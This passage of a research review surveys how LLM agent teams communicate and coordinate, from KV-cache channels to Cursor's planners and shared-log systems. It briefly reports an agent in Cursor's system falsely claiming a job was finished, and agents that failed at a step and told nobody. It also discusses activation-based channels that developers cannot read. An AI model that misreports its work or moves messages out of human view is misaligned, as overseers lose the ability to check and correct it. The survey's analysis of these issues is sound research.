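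Passing on the key-value cache lets the recipient continue as if it had read the sender's context itself, but different models store different numbers in their caches, so they need an adapter to translate. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) points out that an earlier adapter works only if both models have the same context, so it can't help agents that need to tell each other something new. The paper's own adapter sends a compressed summary of what the recipient lacks. In early experiments with different contexts, it was 8.5 times faster than text and gave more accurate answers. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount of data by sending the cache of a single layer.

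All these methods need access to the models' internals. Ramesh and Li's technique doesn't work with models that customers can reach only through a company's interface, including most of the leading commercial ones, unless the company builds the channel.

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that text is a poor medium for agents. A model's internal state contains far more detail than a sentence, and many different states lead to the same sentence, so the recipient cannot recover the sender's state. These losses add up over a long conversation. The argument shows that text loses information, but not that this loss causes agents to fail. In the transcripts of coding agents, many messages were clear enough, but the recipients read them too late or ignored them. A richer channel would not fix either problem.

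Zhou and colleagues accept that one large advantage of plain language is that people can read it, find mistakes and step in. Ramesh and Li see a trade-off between how readable a message is and how much information it carries, and suggest that people might one day interpret an activation by looking at what it makes the receiving model believe. Until someone develops such a method, a developer whose agents exchange activations cannot check what one agent promised another. Anyone who reads the Jinja agents' messages can find the wrong default value, but if the agents had exchanged activations, the developer would have seen only a failed test.

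## Reports from large agent teams in use

Some companies that sell AI tools have published accounts of running teams of dozens or hundreds of agents for hours or weeks. The failures they report are probably the most reliable part, since a company gains little by inventing them.

### A lead agent and its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the team of agents behind Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. A lead agent plans the search and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent researches one part of the question in its own context and reports its findings to the lead agent, which then writes the answer or starts more subagents. The subagents don't talk to each other, so their coordination depends on the lead agent's instructions.

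In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave subagents instructions that were too short. When it told them to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear limits on its task. Anthropic also put instructions in the lead agent's prompt on how many subagents to use, because it sometimes started 50 for a simple question.

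On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This probably overstates what teamwork adds. By Anthropic's count, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team had nearly four times the single agent's tokens. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal numbers of steps, their best team barely beat a single agent on web searches.

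Anthropic admits that the lead agent cannot redirect subagents while they work and must wait for the whole batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the team.

### Decisions that nobody writes down

A day before Anthropic's article came out, Walden Yan argued against running agents in parallel in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan works at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. He imagines two subagents building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

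Giving both subagents the full task would fix the misunderstanding but not the clash of styles. The agent drawing the pipes also chooses the colours, the scale and perhaps the speed of the game, and the agent drawing the bird can't see those choices. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions" and conflicting decisions produce bad results. He recommends one agent with one continuous context, plus a second model that condenses the history when it gets too long. Agents could in theory talk out their differences, but he thought that in 2025 this wouldn't be much more reliable than using a single agent.

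Yan offers no measurements, and he admits that his example may seem contrived. The later experiments with pairs of coding agents support him, since exchanging messages recovered little of what the pairs lost by splitting the work.

Yan and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. Anthropic's subagents mostly read. If two of them look up the directors of two different companies, both lists can go into the answer unchanged. Yan is thinking of agents that write parts of one product, where each part has to fit the others. Anthropic says that most coding has less work that can truly run in parallel than research does, and that agents are not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan accepts subagents that only answer questions.

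By April 2026 Cognition was selling multi-agent systems, and Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, now objected only to teams in which several agents write at once. He recommends having one agent write while others advise. For example, a separate agent reviews Devin's code before a person sees it, and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Yan says this works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's context, the reverse of his earlier advice to share everything. A fresh reviewer has a shorter context and may question instructions that the coding agent took for granted. The coding agent then has to decide which complaints matter, because it knows what the user asked for. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context.

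Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little information about, and to write as if the other agents had information they had never been given. Those agents did not share discoveries with the rest of the team unless Cognition worked on getting them to. Yan calls free networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

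### From locks to planners

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first tried a team of agents with equal status. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) described how they coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before claiming one.

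Agents held the lock on the shared file too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin then removed the lock and let a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents kept choosing small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

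Lin describes several attempts at a replacement in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A fixed plan made the whole team wait for its slowest worker. A single agent that planned, assigned, reviewed and merged at the same time began to sleep at random and to claim that the job was finished when it wasn't. In the final design, agents at the same level don't talk to one another. A root planner divides the project and can appoint planners for parts of it. Workers take tasks from the planners, do them in their own copies of the code and don't know about one another. When a worker finishes, it writes one note with its results, its concerns and any departures from the plan, and the software passes the note to the planner that set the task.

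Lin removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could stop the whole team, as many agents left their own tasks to fix the same mistake and got in each other's way.

The evidence that the locks failed is convincing, because logs record the time agents spend waiting. It is harder to say how much the planners helped, because Cursor also moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 early in the project, and Lin doesn't report what fewer agents would have achieved with the same design.

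### What came of the browser

Cursor tested its planners and workers by having them build a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for about a week, making up to 1,000 changes an hour, and wrote more than a million lines of code.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, a programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had written that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Lin's tolerance for errors may explain much of this. He describes the error rate as small and constant, but a single error can stop a program from compiling, so a team can keep its error rate low and never have a working version. He later suggested keeping a separate, clean copy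 that an agent regularly repairs.

The critic then built a browser with one Codex agent in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, opened his own website in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. This is the closest single-agent comparison for Cursor's project. It isn't a fair one, because a skilled person steered the agent and aimed only at basic pages, while Cursor's team ran without help. It shows that a basic browser doesn't require hundreds of agents, and that lines of code and changes per hour are poor measures of whether a team is succeeding.

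### Agents that all have the same idea

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a rare comparison of a team with independent agents. Forty-five agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that each searched an assigned section alone found 21 using 6.5 million.

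The team found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found about three, but roughly half of the flaws the team found were in directories that the independent agents were not allowed to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the directories that both could search. The team's main advantage may therefore have been its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find.

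Agents looking for flaws don't depend on each other's work. To test a project where agents do, Anthropic had teams of up to 80 build a fantasy game over 12 hours. One team fell into the symmetry trap even though it had a working forum. When 30 copies of a model started at the same moment, 18 of them created a Git branch, a separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Teams running on the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them. Teams on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked in shared files and merged their work. Telling agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. The games were bad in every version because they didn't run at human speed and their interfaces made no sense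 to a player.

### Shared notes instead of messages

Researchers have since built systems that keep agents informed without an orchestrator, and have tested them against single agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLM, which replaces the lead agent with a task queue and a shared log. Agents write short notes in the log about what they have established and what has failed, and can attach files for others to copy. Each agent still submits its own complete solution.

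The queue avoids most of Cursor's trouble with locks because the software manages the claims. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. The software also shows which agents are still running, so the others can avoid waiting for one that stops midway.

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. These are the results with Claude Opus 5.5:

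| Team | Success | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Claude Code agent | 82% | 131 min | $20.31 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 80% | 139 min | $30.88 |
| Two DeLM agents | 93% | 65 min | $17.91 |
| Four DeLM agents | 89% | 53 min | $29.98 |

Two agents with a shared log were faster, cheaper and more often right than one. Claude Code's subagents made performance worse, partly because they repeated each other's investigations. DeLM also performed best on ten long programming tasks, though ten tasks per benchmark is a small sample.

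With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents ran 1.54 times as fast as one Codex agent. This figure may be slightly too high, because Mao and colleagues picked tasks on which Codex with this model took a long time and seem to have reused those timings as the baseline. Some tasks may be in the set only because Codex happened to run slowly on them that time.

Their most useful experiment removed one part of DeLM at a time. Without information about who was doing what, two agents were slower than one because they claimed overlapping work. When the researchers replaced the shared log with direct messages, two agents were only 3% to 9% faster than one. Agents can search and correct a log later, while a message reaches its recipients only once. But removing any one part lowered success by only about three points, while the whole system led by 12 or 13. The shared log therefore explains the gain in speed much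 better than the gain in accuracy.

Notes help only if agents write down what matters. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent held facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

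Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRadio*, address the timing of messages, which coding agents often read too late. In their system, a small program waits for messages in the background and shows them to the agent between two steps of its work. The agent never has to stop to check an inbox. Ren and colleagues tested it on 124 difficult questions about large codebases, with Claude Opus 4.6:

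| Set-up | Questions solved | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| Best of six runs by one agent | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents that split the work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| Four agents that also agree on a plan and review the results | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| The same four with background messages | 62.1% | $19.45 |

With background messages, the team solved 15 questions that it had failed without them, and failed two that it had solved. In one task, agents needed records that a storage server doesn't produce by default. In the team without background messages, one agent tried to switch the records on, failed and told nobody. Another found the right setting and never mentioned it. In the team with background messages, an agent switched on the records for everybody and posted them, and the score rose from 11 of 16 points to all 16.

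The last step in the table changes a prompt as well as the delivery, asking agents to post discoveries as they make them. So the gain comes from posting during the work as well as from getting messages sooner. The six runs by one agent are also a weak control, because Ren and colleagues kept the best complete run instead of combining six answers to each question. The full team cost about $31 per solved question, against $9 for one agent. These questions suit a team well, because the agents aren't allowed to change the code and so have nothing to merge.

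### Up to 1,024 equals

Lin's team of equals stalled at 20 agents, but *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran as many as 1,024 without an orchestrator. Every agent gets the same prompt except for its worker number. Each agent claims a part of the work on a shared board, builds it, checks it and merges it into the common code. The software delivers direct messages and new notes to agents while they work, and the prompt tells them to message another agent directly only when both are about to edit the same thing.

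Zhan and colleagues launch one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so that each new agent can read the earlier claims. The identical agents therefore face different situations, unlike the 30 agents that started together in Anthropic's game.

On the five hardest tasks of the ProgramBench benchmark, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to rebuild a program from scratch. They could run the original but not read its code. One agent passed 19.3% of the hidden tests, eight agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. The single agent is a fairer baseline than most, because the researchers prompted it to continue whenever it tried to stop early.

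On one of the five programs, the document converter pandoc, scores rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Zhan and colleagues report the time but not the cost. The launch schedule allows about 700 agent-hours in total for 128 agents and about 4,800 for 1,024, so the last four points took roughly seven times as much work.

Zhan and colleagues also describe habits that the agents developed without instructions. With 128 agents, some began to choose reviewers by past experience. With 1,024, an agent with code to merge would ask several colleagues, take the first to reply and cancel the other requests. These are selected episodes without counts, so they show that such habits can arise but not how common or useful they are.

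Other evidence on large teams without a leader is mixed. *Silo-Bench*, a controlled test from earlier in 2026, found that the models of the time largely could not coordinate in teams of 50 to 100 agents. Its agents acted in rounds and saw each message only in the round after it was sent. But Zhan and colleagues mention an earlier project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler without an orchestrator, using lock files to claim tasks. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, whereas agents with a lock for each task would wait only if they wanted the same task.

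When agents rebuild an existing program, each one can also easily check its own work by comparing its output with the original's. Yan points out that the browser and the compiler shared this advantage and that most real software lacks it. Anthropic's game had no original to compare with, and the 80 agents that built it produced a bad game.

The number of agents may matter less than how they share their work. Mao and colleagues also had agents rebuild pandoc, using Claude Opus 5.5 with a two-hour limit. One agent passed 30% of the tests and four agents using DeLM passed 50%, about the same share as 128 agents using Agensh passed in six hours. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but their single agents scored within four points of each other.
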